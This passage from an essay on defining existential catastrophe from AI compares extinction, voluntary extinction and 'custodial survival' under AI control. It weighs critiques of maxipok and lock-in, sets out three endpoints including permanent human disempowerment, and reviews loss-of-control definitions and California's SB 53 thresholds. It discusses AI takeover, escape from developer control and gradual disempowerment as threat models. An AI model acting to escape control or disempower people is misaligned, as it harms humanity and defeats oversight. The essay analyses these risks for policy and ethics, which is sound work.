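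| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone not to have children | Custodial survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad if nobody suffers | As bad as whatever the captives suffer |
| Further loss: total well-being | Terrible, mainly because of the lives that never begin | Almost as bad | Almost as bad, if the AI systems waste the rest of the future |
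| Further loss: culture, knowledge and memory | Terrible for both reasons | Very bad | Much less bad, if captives keep most of these things |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but better afterwards | Good | Worse than fading away, because human life goes on |

Only the total well-being view puts all three events close together. A person who most regrets the loss of music, friendship and the memory of earlier generations has a strong reason to prevent extinction but would still find much to value in a world of comfortable captives. Defenders are therefore right that many moral theories support preventing extinction, but fewer theories support putting survival in comfortable captivity in the same category. The main exceptions are theories that value self-government above almost everything else. Some people would rather die than live under a power they could never remove, though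 probably few would make that choice for everyone else.

The equivalence view may understate how bad the gradual extinction would be. Torres notes that people who know humanity is ending might suffer in ways that people in ordinary disasters do not, because they can no longer comfort each other with the thought that life will go on. The philosopher David Benatar, who favours voluntary extinction, thinks the last generation might be so miserable that creating some new people to make the decline more gradual would be justified. Even if being extinct is not bad in itself, a wholly voluntary extinction could do a lot of harm.

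Torres also warns that agreement about extinction can be superficial. Two people may both want to prevent "human extinction", but one means the end of *Homo sapiens* while the other would count machine descendants as human. The second person might even work to create the machines that the first most fears.

### An objection from within the impersonal view

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the far future matters enormously, but still reject maxipok. They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and *K* the expected value of the future if none does. The subscript *x* refers to the action, and *b* to a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. If a future with an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the action improves expected value by:

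(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>) × *K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub> × (*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

The first part, the action's *existential impact*, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, its *trajectory impact*, comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. Give the future a value of 1 if there is no world government and no extinction:

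- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01.
- The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05.

Expected value therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Under maxipok, people should form the government anyway, because doing so raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%.

The result doesn't depend on counting future people. If the government made life 5% worse for someone with 40 years left, they would lose the equivalent of two good years. In return, they would avoid a 1% chance of losing at most 40 years, an expected gain of at most 0.4 years.

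Maxipok would be good advice if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. Small changes to a good future would then hardly matter. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if there are many plausible futures between these extremes.

MacAskill and Assadi consider two arguments for Dichotomy besides the idea that value has an upper limit. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments that could change his mind.

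The other argument is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so a civilisation that misses them achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests the best experiences might be far above the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may work in a similar way.

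Even if one of these arguments is right, different groups might divide up space. If distance makes star systems easy to defend, the first division could last indefinitely. Some groups might use their share very well and others badly, so the total value could be anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible. With thousands of groups, the good and bad shares might average out to much the same total whatever anyone does now, but that seems less plausible if only a few countries or companies control the first settlements.

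The division of space matters for survival without control because the loss of control could also be partial. Suppose that humans and AI systems share the reachable universe, that only the human part has value, and that losing more than 90% of the value counts as an existential catastrophe. Increasing the human share from 9% to 11% then turns a catastrophe into an OK outcome. Increasing it from 11% to 89% does far more good, but that gain doesn't count under maxipok.

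### Do large lock-ins already count?

MacAskill and Assadi think that institutions, values or a distribution of power could become permanent this century, a process they call *lock-in*. A defender of maxipok can reply that the worst lock-ins count as existential catastrophes. If a world government destroyed 95% of the future's value, forming it would be an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent it.

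The reply does not help when the loss is below the threshold. Suppose the government destroyed 60% of the future's value and the threshold was 90%. Under maxipok, people should still form the government, even though expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.40. A threshold of 50% would correct this mistake but leave a similar one for losses of 45%. How often maxipok is mistaken therefore depends on how many likely lock-ins are moderately bad, and nobody has good evidence about that.

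A better defence is that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, so one example of bad advice doesn't refute it. The United States and China might agree not to destroy the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. A rule to avoid disaster could therefore achieve more in practice than a rule to aim for the best future. This defence depends on choosing disasters that everyone recognises, such as extinction, and comfortable captivity might not qualify.

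One could also argue that the effects of everything except extinction will eventually fade, because dictatorships and ideologies never last. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking that its goals have not changed. They add that if this argument were right, it would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives. AI systems that killed everyone and replaced us would be such a civilisation, so the rule would give little reason to prevent an AI takeover.

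MacAskill and Assadi would replace the sole focus on existential risk with a focus on *grand challenges*, meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This would cover the world government, custodial survival and smaller losses of control without drawing a sharp line between catastrophe and success. But nobody can measure the value of the future to within 0.1%. The proposal also relies more on a theory of value than Bostrom's definition does, whereas Cremer and Kemp want researchers to rely on one less.

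### Other places to draw the line

The simplest alternative is to call only extinction existential. US federal law does this, defining an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (U.S. Code, 2022). It uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could significantly harm human civilisation or set it back at the global scale. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security published its first assessment under the law in autumn 2024.

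A definition that covers only extinction would be easy to understand, and it matches what many people already mean by "existential". It suits further-loss views that value culture and memory, since extinction is the only event certain to end both. It suits the total view less well, because on that view a wasted future is nearly as bad as extinction. People who count only those alive now will also find it too narrow, because it leaves out a war that kills 99% of the people alive today.

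Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the broad category but divide it into three endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity it needs for a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment:** humanity loses meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back, even if people remain numerous and prosperous.

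Custodial survival counts as permanent loss of human influence. The endpoints can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same outcome twice. If extinction has an 8% chance and permanent loss of human influence has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 10%, not 18%, because extinction also ends human influence.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate outcomes that follow a global catastrophe from those that arrive without one. For example, suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that humanity would then have a 20% chance of reaching at least one of the three endpoints, for a risk of 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total risk is 5%, and counting only outcomes that follow a catastrophe would miss more than half of it.

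Even researchers who study loss of control may leave out disempowerment, in which humanity survives without control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, rank losses of control by severity and by how hard they are to reverse. Their highest level is for events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. They exclude disempowerment as too uncertain. They also found that official definitions differ on whether loss of control must be permanent. In the International AI Safety Report, loss of control means there is no clear path to regaining it, while in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI it can be reversible.

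Lawmakers have also used much lower thresholds, based on deaths or dollars. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law on AI developers, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to either of these in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it

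The incident must also be of a certain kind. The model might give expert help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

An AI takeover would probably meet this definition even if nobody died, because the systems would escape their developers' control and seize far more than $1 billion of property. Gradual disempowerment might never meet it, because this process could happen without any single damaging incident.

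The low threshold is sensible because the law is meant to make companies assess dangers and report incidents early. But it puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, with the same $1 billion limit, according to a California Assembly analysis. If legislators meant the casualty and dollar limits to be equivalent, they doubled the value of preventing one death or serious injury, from $10 million to $20 million.

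| Definition | Does it include custodial survival? | What it leaves out | Valuation it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost potential | Yes, if the AI systems do little of value | Disasters from which humanity recovers, however many people die | The total view |
| Extinction only | No | Captivity, and a war that kills 99% | Views that value humanity's survival for its own sake |
| Three separate endpoints | Yes, under disempowerment | Disasters from which humanity recovers | Views that care about permanent losses but disagree about which is worst |
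| California's threshold | Probably, if the takeover is sudden | Gradual disempowerment, and the scale of the harm above the threshold | Views that count people alive now |

### Would reporting the endpoints separately be enough?

If forecasters gave a separate probability for each outcome, readers could apply their own values. For example, two forecasters might both report a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI. The table shows the separate estimates behind their totals, with a line for disasters from which humanity recovers. All the probabilities are invented, and the outcomes are mutually exclusive.

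| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8% | 1% |
| Custodial survival with 40 good years | 2% | 9% |
| Disaster that kills half of humanity, followed by recovery | 0% | 5% |
| **Reported risk of existential catastrophe** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Expected loss on the total view | About 10% | About 10% |
| Expected loss for people alive now, 40-year baseline | 8% | 3.5% |
| Expected loss for people alive now, 720-year baseline | 9.9% | 12% |

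The last three rows multiply each probability by the share of value that the outcome destroys. On the total view, the two forecasts are equally bad. For people alive now, A's forecast is more than twice as bad as B's if they would otherwise live ordinary lifespans, but B's is worse if they could expect to live 720 years. Readers could not work out any of this from the two headline figures alone.

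Reporting extinction and disempowerment separately would also prevent some of the confusion in surveys that ask about them together, and would make it harder for journalists to present the combined probability as the chance that everyone dies.

It would still require value judgements, because someone has to choose the endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki chose theirs because they are permanent, which follows from a concern with humanity's long-term future. People who care most about those alive now would also want the line for recoverable disasters and estimates of how long and how well captives would live. A total utilitarian would want to know whether the AI systems' own lives go well.

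Applying the definition of disempowerment also requires a judgement about what counts as "meaningful". Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence by a number from 0 to 1, but they provide no way to measure it and leave open how people should share it. If a dictator and a few hundred officials controlled all the AI systems, humans would still run the world, but nearly everyone would have lost their influence. Forecasters could disagree about whether to count this as disempowerment.

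Permanence is also hard to judge. People might live under AI control for a century without knowing whether they could ever escape, so nobody could say whether a forecast of permanent disempowerment had come true. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that humans lose control for at least 50 years. That forecast would be easier to check, but it would count some takeovers that people later reversed.

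Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. That would work for a world of tortured or starving captives, but it would not settle whether comfortable captivity counts as such a dystopia, because people's answers depend on how much they value unborn lives, self-government and their own chance of a much longer life.

Governments would still have to combine the separate figures when deciding what to do. An official with one safety budget must divide it between preventing takeovers and making them less deadly. The split depends on how much worse the official thinks it would be for people to die than to live under AI control.
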